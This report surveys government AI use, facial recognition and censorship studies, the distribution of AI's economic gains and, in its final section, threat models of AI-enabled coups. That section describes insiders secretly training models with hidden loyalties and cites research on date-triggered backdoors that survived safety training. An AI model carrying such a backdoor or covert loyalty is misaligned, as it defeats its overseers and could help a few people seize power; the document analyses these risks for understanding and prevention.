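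The true share may be higher, because agencies decide for themselves which uses to label higher-risk. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched entries from 2024 and 2025 and found 32 uses that had lost their higher-risk status, nine of them in law enforcement at the Justice Department. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that AI was not the principal basis for a decision. An agency can give that reason even when an AI lead prompted an investigator to open a case, because the investigator can say she made the decision herself.

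Agencies are also supposed to test high-impact systems and give people a way to appeal. They reported an established appeal process for 16 of the 445 uses and gave no answer for 317. Some of those 317 may have one, but a person wrongly flagged by one of these systems can't tell from the list. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), had already told 15 agencies to correct earlier versions of their lists.

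Government departments mostly use AI for the work they already do. According to Brookings, law enforcement accounts for 54% of the Justice Department's AI uses, health for 45% of those at Veterans Affairs, and services and benefits for 52% of those at the Social Security Administration. Google and Meta also use their chips for what they already sell. An owner's existing work may be a better guide to how it will use AI than whether it is public or private.

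### Where the money goes

Spending gives a different picture. Stanford HAI counts $810 million in US federal AI contracts and similar agreements in 2024, and 74% of it came from the Department of Defense. The Treasury accounted for 7%, Veterans Affairs for 5% and Homeland Security for 3%. But agencies gave out far more in research grants, about $5.05 billion. The health department provided 42% of that, the National Science Foundation 38% and the Department of Defense only 2%. Adding contracts and grants together gives a defence share of:

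*($600 million + $112 million) ÷ $5.86 billion = 12%*

Defence therefore gets most of the money if only contracts count, but an eighth of it if grants are included. A government chooses which research its grants support, but a university usually runs the project and decides what to do with the results. Contracts are a closer measure of what governments do with AI they control, because they mostly buy things the government will use itself.

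Its lead has probably grown since then. In June and July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The combined ceiling of $800 million is about what all federal agencies combined spent on AI contracts in 2024, though the Pentagon doesn't have to spend all of it.

European contracts look more civilian. Stanford HAI finds that health bodies accounted for 14% of AI contract spending in 2024, education bodies another 14%, and economic and financial bodies less than 4%. The largest category, at 63%, is "government, national agency or public authority". That category identifies the buyer, not the use, so it could include police forces and ministries of defence. European governments can also keep sensitive military contracts out of public databases. The data are good evidence that European states spend a fair amount on AI for health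 and education, but they don't measure how much goes to coercion.

### What secrecy hides

The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to report their AI uses for the American list, and other agencies can leave out national security uses, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications* reports that the Justice Department says its list is incomplete because of restrictions on sharing information. The lists also do not cover AI that the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting team, used in other agencies, according to Brookings.

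These gaps all hide similar uses, so the published shares understate how much governments use AI for force and surveillance, though it is hard to say by how much. In 2021 the Pentagon had at least 685 AI projects, by its own count. Adding that figure to the 2025 list would make defence about 16% of the total, more than twice law enforcement's share, and the Pentagon has surely started many more projects since. Press reports fill in a little of what is missing. For example, Brookings cites the Wall Street Journal's reporting that the Pentagon used Claude, through the contractor Palantir, in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

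Less secretive agencies have also been buying surveillance tools. The Washington Post analysed more than two dozen agencies' disclosures and found that Homeland Security had adopted more sophisticated facial recognition and that the FBI had bought systems that search large collections of images and text for leads. Such disclosures can show that a tool exists, but not whether officials use it on murder suspects or protesters.

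### Protest and facial recognition in China

The strongest causal evidence about a state's motives is from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether local police buy facial recognition to control unrest. They collected news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, and nearly three million government purchasing records. They matched the purchasing records to 7,837 companies that make facial recognition software, 1,095 of which had won at least one contract. They followed each prefecture, a unit of local government below the province, over time, so permanent differences between places could not explain the results.

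Police bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest rose. An increase of about 18 unrest events led to roughly 0.7 extra contracts, compared with an average of 1.7 contracts a quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

An economic slump could have caused both the protests and the purchases. To rule this out, Beraja and colleagues used the weather. When people elsewhere in China are protesting, a local storm can affect whether residents protest too, but it gives the police no reason to buy software. The estimated effect of unrest on purchases was nearly twice as large when they counted only the unrest that weather helped to explain. Weather by itself did not predict purchases, as one would expect if it affects them only through protest.

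Finding out whether the purchases worked was harder. Police buy most where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if facial recognition caused protests. Beraja and colleagues instead asked whether weather that normally encourages unrest had less effect in places where police already had more of the technology. Measuring everything in standard deviations, a common unit of spread, their main estimate is approximately:

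*effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × police AI above the average*

In a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, the effect was 0.92. One standard deviation more AI reduced it by a quarter, to 0.69. The effect fell by more than half where police had also bought high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone made no clear difference, and neither did AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools.

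This result is less certain than the one about purchases. Nobody controls the weather, but the police chose how much AI to buy, and places that bought a lot may have differed from others in ways the researchers could not measure. The main estimate is also borderline statistically significant. Only a quarter of the recorded events were protests, and the rest were demands or threats, such as threats of a boycott. Even if facial recognition did reduce these events, the data cannot show whether people were afraid to speak or the police stopped them in advance.

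The contracts also helped the companies. Within two years of its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a typical firm had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%, including some for commercial customers. Firms also became three times as likely to start exporting, although few did. These police contracts led to larger software gains than contracts with other agencies in the same places. Beraja and colleagues found no sign that firms without contracts lost out.

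One likely reason is the data that government projects provide. A police department in Heilongjiang province, for example, asked for a system that would cover at least 30 million people. A company can use what it learns from a project of that size to improve software for shops and offices. Political control seems to have encouraged innovation in this case, although economists had often argued that autocracies hold it back. The study measured innovation by the number of products, not their quality.

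On the premise about owners' aims, the study by Beraja and colleagues is good evidence that one state, China, bought AI partly to control its citizens. It doesn't show that autocracy was the cause, because it doesn't compare China with a democracy, and an elected city government might also buy cameras after a riot. Beraja and colleagues also say they do not think China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

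### Surveillance patents

Research on surveillance extends beyond states and beyond China. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023) analyzes more than 19,000 papers from the leading conference on computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, and more than 23,000 patents that cited them. Among the papers cited by patents, the share used in at least one surveillance patent rose from 50% in the 1990s to 79% in the 2010s.

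The study also included a close reading of 100 papers and 100 patents. Of these, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents involved extracting data about people, according to Nature Asia's summary of the version published in *Nature* in 2025. Only 1% of the whole sample dealt solely with things that were not human.

These numbers need careful interpretation because Kalluri and colleagues counted a patent as surveillance if it contained any word from a list of indicators. A patent for a camera that either a shopkeeper or a border guard could use might qualify because of one sentence about possible uses. Their definition of human data is also broad enough to include a car's system for detecting pedestrians. And a patent doesn't prove that anyone built the product.

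The trend shows the direction of a whole field, but it is weak evidence about state ownership. Universities and technology companies wrote most of the heavily cited research, and the patents don't show which inventions a government later bought. Kalluri and colleagues found that for most institutions and countries whose papers led to patents, a majority of those papers were used for surveillance. If the pattern is that general, the type of owner probably doesn't explain it.

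### What models say about politics

China's government also influences models it doesn't own. Since August 2023, its rules have required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Under a 2024 technical standard, developers must keep a bank of questions their model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them in tests. It must also answer nearly all of a second set of questions, so a developer can't pass by making it refuse everything.

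For *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to models from China and elsewhere. DeepSeek refused 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while models from OpenAI and Meta refused less than 3%. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers.

At least two explanations for this do not involve orders to developers. Chinese models may have learned from a Chinese internet that the state had already censored, or the language of the question may affect how they respond. Pan and Xu therefore asked every question in both Chinese and English. Even in English, the Chinese models refused more often than non-Chinese models, and the gap between countries was larger than the gap between languages. Deliberate training to satisfy the rules is therefore the most likely explanation, although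 a nervous company might train its models to refuse more than the law demands.

State influence through data is harder to see, and it reaches foreign models too. Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and colleagues searched a large public collection of Chinese training text. About 1.6% of the documents closely matched articles that the Chinese state had written or coordinated, roughly forty times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. When they trained a small model further on such articles, its answers became more favourable to the government. Commercial models from American companies also described China's institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. The state could influence these models without approaching the companies, by publishing a great deal of text that was free to copy.

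*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (2024), by Maarten Buyl and colleagues at Ghent University and elsewhere, compares how models describe about 4,000 political figures. The models then rated how positive each description was. The ratings differed by the region a model came from and by the language of the question. For example, models rated critics of Beijing such as Jimmy Lai, a Hong Kong publisher, more highly in English than in Chinese. Models from different American companies also disagreed with each other, so a government isn't the only possible source of a slant. One weakness is that each model rated its own descriptions, so the same bias could affect both steps. The study also can't separate the effects of a developer's choices from those of its training data.

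Democratic governments have started to use their buying power to influence what AI models say. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and named diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an ideology to keep out. The order is much narrower than China's rules because it doesn't apply to models sold to the public, but it could still affect them if developers don't want to maintain two versions. FedScoop reports that part of the health department uses AI to find grants and job descriptions that conflict with Trump's orders against DEI programmes. Supporters could reasonably say that an elected president is entitled to direct his own departments, but to a researcher who loses a grant, this may feel like political screening.

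### Weather, disease and benefits

Governments also use AI to provide services that companies have little reason to offer. A storm warning, for example, helps everyone who hears it, including people who would never pay for one. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which 35 countries support, began running its own AI forecasting system in February 2025. It reports that the system outperforms its conventional model by up to 20% on some measures and uses about a thousandth of the energy to make each forecast. That summer, India's agriculture ministry used this system together with one from Google to send monsoon forecasts to about 38 million farmers, which can help them avoid planting too early and losing their seed.

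Public money also pays for the data behind some of the best-known company models. Google DeepMind trained its weather model GraphCast on the European centre's historical records, and AlphaFold on about 170,000 protein structures from a public database. Scientists had spent decades determining those structures, largely on government grants. A company would probably not have paid for that work and then given the results to its competitors.

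GAO found in *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) that uses of generative AI, which produces text or images, rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024 across 11 agencies. The report describes work at the health department to detect polio outbreaks by extracting information from scientific publications, and a Veterans Affairs project to improve medical imaging. The CIO Council's *AI in Action* reports that the Social Security Administration uses AI to help staff decide disability claims more quickly and consistently. These accounts describe what agencies hope to achieve, and there is much less evidence on whether patients or claimants are better off.

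A government can also harm people it has no wish to repress. In 2016 Australia began using an automated system, later nicknamed Robodebt, to find people it had overpaid in welfare benefits. The system spread a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned $26,000 in the first half of the year and was unemployed in the second would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, and would get a demand to repay benefits she had been entitled to. The method was far simpler than AI, but the government's motive was to save money, and people worry that private owners of AI will have the same motive.

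### Elections, courts and budgets

After legal challenges, the Australian government conceded in 2019 that its method had no proper legal basis. It eventually stopped the scheme and agreed to a settlement worth about A$1.8 billion. In 2020 a Dutch court ended a system that combined government records to predict who might commit benefit fraud. Citizens in both countries could sue the government and win, but the Australian scheme had run for more than three years and wrongly pursued over 400,000 people before the government gave in.

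Legislatures can also act before harm occurs. Since February 2025 the European Union has banned some uses of AI, including predicting from a person's profile alone that they will commit a crime. The ban covers police as well as companies, but the law does not apply to military or national security uses. The budget cycle is a cruder check, because it slows good and bad projects equally. Brookings notes that US agencies must start planning their spending a year and a half before the financial year begins. By the time it begins, a better model may have replaced the one they planned to buy.

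Democracies use surveillance technology too. In a 2019 index for the Carnegie Endowment, Steven Feldstein found AI surveillance in 51% of advanced democracies and 37% of closed autocracies. Wealth probably explains much of this gap, since rich countries can afford more technology. The index records only whether a country has the technology. The main difference may be in how governments use it and whether anyone can object.

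Trade data give a better sense of motive. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the same economists as *AI-tocracy*, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than strong democracies to import facial recognition from China, particularly in years of domestic unrest. It found no such pattern in imports of other advanced Chinese technology or of AI from the United States. This is a correlation, but it closely resembles what happened inside China, where police bought the same technology after protests.

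## Who receives the economic gains?

Generative AI was worth about $172 billion a year to its American users in early 2026, according to an estimate that Stanford HAI reports. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of roughly $44 billion from customers worldwide at about that time. On these figures, the largest measured gain from AI went to its users rather than its owners.

Besides benefiting users, AI brings money to shareholders, suppliers of chips and land, and some workers. Some countries also gain far more than others. Researchers measure these gains in different ways, including surveys, share prices and job counts, so nobody can simply add them up to find each group's share. The groups also overlap. For example, a nurse may use ChatGPT for free, own a little Microsoft stock through her pension, and have a daughter who can't find a first job.

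### What is AI worth to its users?

Economists call the users' gain consumer surplus, which is what they would have paid for a product, less what they did pay. Prices are little help when the product is free, so the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran online experiments with 1,400 people in 2025 and 2,000 in early 2026. They asked how much money each person would want in return for giving up all generative AI tools for a month. The average American user wanted $125, and about 115 million adults used the tools:

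*115 million × $125 × 12 months = $172.5 billion a year*

The average is misleading, because half of all users would give up AI for $11.40 a month or less, and that half accounts for less than 5% of the total value. Most of the value goes to a minority who would demand far more. They are probably people who use AI at work every day, since frequency of use was the best predictor of the amount someone asked for. The median rose to $11.40 from $3.40 a year earlier, so the typical user is gaining too, but from a low base.

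The method may well overstate the gain. People tend to demand more for giving up something they have than they would pay to get it, and a few very large answers can raise the average a lot. Some of the value may also come from keeping up with others who use AI. A student whose classmates all write with AI might want $100 to go without it for a month, even if the class as a whole would be no worse off without it. The total leaves out losses to people whom AI harms, such as an illustrator who loses commissions, and savings to people who pay less for something because a company used AI to make it.

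### How much do innovators keep?

In 2004 the Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American business had kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations since the Second World War. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, explains the calculation. Nordhaus counted only profits above a normal return for investment and risk. Innovators took about 7% of the gain in the first year, and their extra profits then shrank by 20% a year as patents ran out and rivals copied or improved on the product. Society kept the benefit for much longer. If one discounts future gains at 9% a year, these numbers give roughly his result:

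*7% × 9 ÷ (9 + 20) = 2.2%*

This is an average over very different industries. Nobody can charge much for public-domain knowledge, such as that used in weather forecasting, whereas a drug company with a strong patent may keep a large part of the gain. The table shows how much the answer depends on the two assumptions. The last two rows use invented numbers.

| | Share of the gain in the first year | Yearly fall in extra profits | Innovators keep |
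|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus's average | 7% | 20% | 2.2% |
| AI that rivals copy quickly | 7% | 50% | 1.1% |
| AI with a well-protected lead | 30% | 5% | 19% |

Open-weight models trail the best closed models by only a short time, which suggests that AI developers will struggle to keep much of the economic gain. But Anthropic's paying customers paid several times what it cost to serve them, a markup more like the drug industry's. A developer that used its best model only internally might keep even more of the gain.

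Investors seem to expect AI developers to do much better than the average. They valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion when it listed. If that were 2.2% of the value its innovations will bring to society, the total would be:

*$1.5 trillion ÷ 0.022 = $68 trillion*

That is more than twice what the United States produces in a year, from one company. Some of the $1.5 trillion is a normal return on investors' money, but they had put in only about a tenth of that amount before the listing. Anthropic may keep an unusually large share of the gains, or investors may be overvaluing it. Nordhaus thought investors made that mistake in the dot-com boom. Computer, software and telecoms firms gained about $6 trillion in value between 1995 and 2000, but his estimates justified only about $400 billion.

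Even if the 2.2% applies to AI, users will not necessarily get the other 97.8%. Some of it will go to businesses that use AI and don't lower their prices, and some to the developers' suppliers. A small percentage of a very large gain can also make a few people extremely rich.

### Founders, investors and pension savers

Anthropic's seven co-founders together own about 10% of the company, according to a Reuters calculation in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). At the offer price of $83 a share, their stake was worth nearly $150 billion, or about $21 billion each if they hold equal amounts. The shares opened at $111.50, which added about $50 billion to the stake's value. The founders couldn't sell all their shares at once without driving the price down, so these figures are an imperfect measure of their gains. If they keep their pledge to give away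 80%, roughly $120 billion at the offer price will go to causes they choose.

Share ownership in general is very unequal. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, gives figures for all public stock that American households held in 2023. The last column applies them to an imagined $1 trillion rise in the value of shares that goes entirely to 130 million households.

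| Households, by wealth | Share of public stock | Average gain per household |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% | $415,000 |
| Next 9% | 39% | $33,000 |
| Next 40% | 6% | $1,200 |
| Poorest 50% | 1% | $150 |

These figures cover all listed companies. Ownership of AI companies has probably been less equal so far than ownership of listed companies overall, because the leading developers grew mostly while they were private, when ordinary savers could not buy their shares directly. This problem isn't limited to AI, since private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

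Anthropic's listing let pension savers own a small part of the company. One analytics firm expected index funds, which hold shares in many companies for ordinary investors, to buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year. Those shares were about 5% of the company, so the funds would own less than 2% of it. Savers also have an indirect stake through funds that hold shares in Amazon and Google, which both own part of Anthropic.

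### Suppliers of chips and land

Anthropic spent 58 cents of every dollar of revenue on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Much of the gain from AI may therefore go to the suppliers of that compute and infrastructure. Trammell points to the railways, where most of the growth went to people who traded goods more cheaply and little to railway owners and engineers.

Cloud companies spend part of their revenue on chips, and chip designers spend part of theirs on components. Epoch AI estimates that high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, makes up 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all of it. This spending is revenue for suppliers, not profit, and adding up sales along the chain would count the same dollar several times. Suppliers can also gain as shareholders. Micron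 and the chip manufacturer TSMC bought Anthropic shares in its private placement.

Landowners probably get much less. Trammell cites an estimate that natural resources, including land but excluding most of the value of city sites, account for about 5% of the world's income. The estimate covers the whole economy, so it is a weak guide to AI. For example, a field with a high-voltage connection may be worth far more to a data centre company than an ordinary field, at least while connections are scarce.

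### Young workers

The best current evidence on jobs comes from payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, a payroll company, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time American employees each month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do, then compared employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, with employment in June 2026.

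They found no mass loss of jobs. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in exposed occupations was therefore below where it would have been if it had kept pace:

*1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 19%*

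The gap was 15% a year earlier. It opened mainly because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, perhaps because AI is better at textbook knowledge than at knowledge gained through practice. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, not to help them do the tasks.

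Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates for the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap kept growing long after rates peaked, and that it remains when they account for how strongly rates affect each occupation. Stronger objections are that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and that the gap is smaller in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, their summary of the update, attributes part of the difference from the surveys to recent changes in how the Census Bureau weights its data. The researchers call their results descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the whole gap.

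Other studies disagree less than they seem to. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in exposed Danish occupations, but their data ended in 2024, before most of the recent widening. Yale's Budget Lab found that the overall mix of American occupations was not changing unusually fast, but a problem that mainly affects people in their early twenties could easily fail to show up in such an average. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of young workers in exposed occupations in the United States and Britain.

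Workers who keep their jobs may not gain much either. Studies that Stanford HAI collected found that AI made customer support staff 14–15% more productive, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little sign of change in base pay. Employers or their customers have presumably received most of the gain so far, although base pay leaves out bonuses and shares. AI developers have few employees to pay relative to their revenue, which is about $14 million per employee at Anthropic.

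### Rich and poor countries

About 83% of the world's private AI investment in 2025 went to companies in the United States, or roughly $840 for each American. India received about $3 per person. Of the 15 countries that attracted the most investment, all except China and India were high-income. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI.

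These figures show where companies are based, which is a poor measure of where the gains end up. Some of an American developer's revenue pays for chips made in Taiwan and memory made in South Korea. Users in Kenya or Peru also benefit, but company accounts don't record those benefits.

Adoption is closer to a measure of users' gains. Stanford HAI finds that adoption rises strongly with income per person, although some countries, including Singapore at 61%, have higher adoption than their income predicts. Microsoft has estimated that about 25% of working-age people in the "Global North" used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14% in the "Global South". Those groups match income levels only roughly.

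Adoption estimates also depend heavily on the method. Stanford HAI's international comparison puts American adoption at 28.3%, in 24th place, while the survey behind its consumer surplus estimate puts it at 56% of adults. Countries can therefore be meaningfully compared only within one data set. Adoption also doesn't measure how much people gain, since someone who asks one free question a month may count the same as a programmer who uses AI all day. At $20 a month, a subscription costs less than 0.5% of average income in the United States but 24% in a country where people earn $1,000 a year. But developers sell cheaper plans in some poorer countries, and free versions reach many more people.

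### What decides labour's share?

The economist Loukas Karabarbounis defines the labour share as the part of an economy's income that workers receive for their labour. Most of the rest goes to owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and software. How the labour and capital shares change as capital grows depends largely on the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily firms can replace workers with capital or capital with workers. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, σ is 2.

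Economists often describe production with this formula, in which *Y* is output, *K* is capital, *L* is labour and *a* sets how much capital matters:

*Y = [aKʳ + (1 − a)Lʳ]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ*

If competition pays each worker and each machine what the last one adds to output, the shares follow:

*capital's share ÷ labour's share = a ÷ (1 − a) × (K ÷ L)ʳ*

Suppose capital starts with 40% of income and labour with 60%, a ratio of 0.67, and capital per worker then rises tenfold. If σ is 1.5, *r* is one third, so the ratio rises by a factor of the cube root of ten, to 1.44, and capital's share becomes 1.44 ÷ 2.44, or 59%. If σ is 0.5, *r* is −1, so the ratio falls by a factor of ten, to 0.067, and capital's share drops to 6%.

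| σ | Capital's share afterwards | Wages | Total income from capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 2.4 times as high | Falls by three quarters |
| 1 | 40% | 2.5 times as high | 2.5 times as high |
| 1.5 | 59% | 2.1 times as high | 4.6 times as high |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 87% | No change | 10 times as high |

Wages can rise even when labour's share falls. When σ is 1.5, labour's share falls from 60% to 41%, but wages double because total output triples. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) argues that this is the more likely outcome. It proves that, in a competitive economy, wages are highest at a particular labour share. If labour's share is above that level, more automation lowers the share and raises wages.

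Most past estimates of σ are below 1. Trammell cites a review of 77 studies that found this consistently for the United States. The usual reason is that machines have needed people to run them, so a firm with ten times as many lorries and the same number of drivers gains little. Self-driving lorries would change that, and AI agents could do the same for office work. But σ could stay low if a few necessary tasks still needed people. For example, if the law requires an accountant to sign each set of accounts, a firm whose AI prepares a thousand sets a day can sell only as many as its accountants can sign.

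AI could also lower labour's share without changing σ, by moving tasks from workers to machines, which raises *a* in the formula. Krugman recounts how the economist David Ricardo had decided by 1821 that machinery was often harmful to workers, an effect economists now call capital-biased technological change. Globalisation and weak competition between firms can lower labour's share too, and it is difficult to separate the causes in real data. Grossman and Oberfield (2022) write in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share* that existing studies together explain the decline "many times over", and it would be just as easy to attribute too much of the next fall to AI.

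### Will the owners of capital get everything?

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns on it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, when σ (the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor) was below 1 and extra capital lowered the return on all capital, but will be right once machines can do everything workers do. More capital would then stay useful no matter how much there already was, and capital's share of income would approach 100%.

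Capital is also distributed much less equally than income. On the Gini scale, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything, American income before redistribution scores 0.42 and wealth 0.75. The poorest half of Americans have about half of their wealth in real estate, typically their own homes, which automation would not make more productive. Poor countries usually catch up by importing equipment that makes their plentiful labour more productive. They would lose this route if labour were no longer scarce anywhere, because investors would have little reason to go where it was cheap.

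The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share of income may rise but not that it must approach 100%. People build more capital only while it earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward them for waiting. He suggests that AI hardware might lose 30% of its value each year, because the rapid progress that makes machines good substitutes for workers also makes older machines obsolete. If savers wanted another 3%, a machine would have to earn 33% of its price every year. If returns fell below that level, capital would stop growing, and its share of income might then be 70% or 80%.

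Obsolescence is a weaker obstacle than this suggests, because it also makes new machines cheaper. Suppose a machine costs $100 and has to earn $33 a year. If the price of an equally good machine falls by 30% a year, it costs $17 after five years and has to earn only about $5.50 a year. Savers could keep adding machines even as each one became less useful. Shortages of land, energy or minerals, which Albrecht also mentions, seem more likely to stop them.

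Consumers' preferences may matter more. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, Trammell concedes that the original argument was too hasty, because some goods are "human-intrinsic", meaning that people value having a human provide them. For example, people may want a human musician at a concert even if a robot plays just as well. If they always spent 30% of their income on work that only people could provide, labour's share could not fall much below 30%, however capable the machines were. Nobody knows how much people would spend this way if everything else became cheap, or whether most of the money would go to a few famous performers.

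The two sides also disagree about tax. Trammell and Patel want a progressive global tax on capital, but Albrecht argues that savers would respond by investing less, which would lower wages while workers still mattered to production. Their disagreement is partly about timing, because a tax that suits a fully automated economy could hurt workers in the decades before it.

### Why some needs have no buyer

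Companies respond to what people can pay, so an urgent need can still attract no investment. Sleeping sickness, a disease that tsetse flies spread in rural Africa, kills nearly everyone who goes untreated. For decades, the main drug for its late stage contained arsenic and killed about one in twenty patients. In 1990 American regulators approved eflornithine, a much safer drug. Its manufacturer stopped making it during the 1990s because the patients were too poor to pay for it. In 2000 other companies began selling eflornithine to Americans as a cream for unwanted facial hair. In 2001, after a campaign by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, the original manufacturer agreed to supply it free for sleeping sickness.

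AI could make it much cheaper to find such drugs, but that would not give the patients any money. Suppose a new treatment costs $50 million to discover and $50 million to test, and 2,000 patients a year can pay $10 each. If AI made discovery free, a company would still have to spend $50 million on testing to earn $20,000 a year. While chips are scarce, the company could also rent its computing power to someone developing a cosmetic instead of using it to find the drug.

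Measures of consumer surplus have a similar bias, because they value a benefit by how much people would pay for it or accept to give it up. A farmer who lives on $2 a day could pay at most about $60 a month for a cure that would save her life, while the average American user wanted twice that amount to go a month without AI.

Cheaper research does help when governments or charities pay for it. In 2018 European regulators endorsed fexinidazole, the first all-pill treatment for sleeping sickness. The non-profit Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative found it by searching compounds that companies had abandoned, and governments and charities funded most of the work. AI could speed up such searches, and AlphaFold's free database already includes proteins from the parasites that cause several neglected diseases. Someone would still have to pay for the trials and get the pills to remote villages.

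## Could control of AI turn into lasting political power?

Being first to develop advanced AI could bring lasting political power even if it brings no lasting commercial advantage. A developer that is four months ahead might earn perhaps four months of extra profit, but whoever had that lead could hold power indefinitely if they used it to remove everyone who might challenge them.

Power is now fairly widely spread. According to *Extreme power concentration*, by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, no company earns even 1%, and over two billion people live in electoral democracies. One reason is that rulers need other people. Dean Ball observes in *These Parchment Barriers* that a state has always needed soldiers and police to use force, officials to run its offices, and taxpayers to fund it. In the United States, taxes on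 personal income and payrolls bring in more than 80% of federal revenue. Ball, who leads a policy team at OpenAI but was giving his own view, thinks that robots, AI officials and income from data centres could end this dependence, which would leave people with little to bargain with.

### Coups without soldiers

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Some commanders ignored orders to drag legislators out, many soldiers held back, and within three hours the legislators had voted the decree down.

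Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues in roughly four steps that AI could remove this obstacle.

1. Seizing power has required help from many people, any of whom could refuse or warn others.
2. AI becomes able to do most of the work of soldiers, officials and weapons engineers.
3. A few people get these systems to obey them and nobody else.
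4. They act before anyone of comparable strength can stop them.

A head of state might order that military AI obey him personally. An insider at an AI company might secretly train models to serve her, and the government might then use them without knowing. Executives or officials could also demand exclusive access to the strongest systems, citing security or productivity. In Forethought's extreme case, one person has millions of superintelligent systems. These could design weapons without human engineers who might raise the alarm, or hack the robots an army already uses.

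Some evidence suggests that training a hidden loyalty into an AI model is technically possible. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour, especially in the largest models. But reacting to a date is far simpler than working towards a coup for years while passing every test. An insider would also have to hide the training from colleagues.

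The second step, replacing soldiers with machines, looks the least likely to happen soon. Armies adopt new equipment slowly, and in a democracy the legislature has to fund it, so legislators would have years to notice the change. Forethought's best answer is that plotters don't need the whole army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions, which might mean only a few thousand soldiers, partly because other units wait to see who is winning. But a force that small is better suited to capturing a capital than to running a country afterwards. The plotters would still need tax offices, power stations and hospitals to keep working, and without AI officials they would have to persuade or frighten the people who run them.

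A successful coup of this kind might be unusually hard to undo. The political scientist Milan Svolik studied 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders such as ministers and army officers removed about two thirds of them, and popular uprisings removed about a tenth. A ruler whose guards and officials were loyal machines would have much less to fear from insiders. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* suggests that AI could therefore produce more stable and totalitarian states than any so far. But the ruler would still grow old, and a struggle over who inherits the machines could bring down the regime.

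### When a state stops needing its people

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine describe a slower route in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). Governments pay for schools, roads and hospitals partly because healthy, educated people produce more and pay more tax. If AI did nearly all the work, labour's share of income could shrink until most government revenue came from data centres. Spending on people would then bring the state little return. Drago and Laine expect that governments and companies would invest less in people, and that people would lose the power to demand better treatment.

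The term "intelligence curse" comes from the resource curse, the idea that countries rich in oil or minerals tend to be badly governed. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. They followed countries over time, some of them back to 1800, and found that countries did not generally become less democratic as their income from resources rose.

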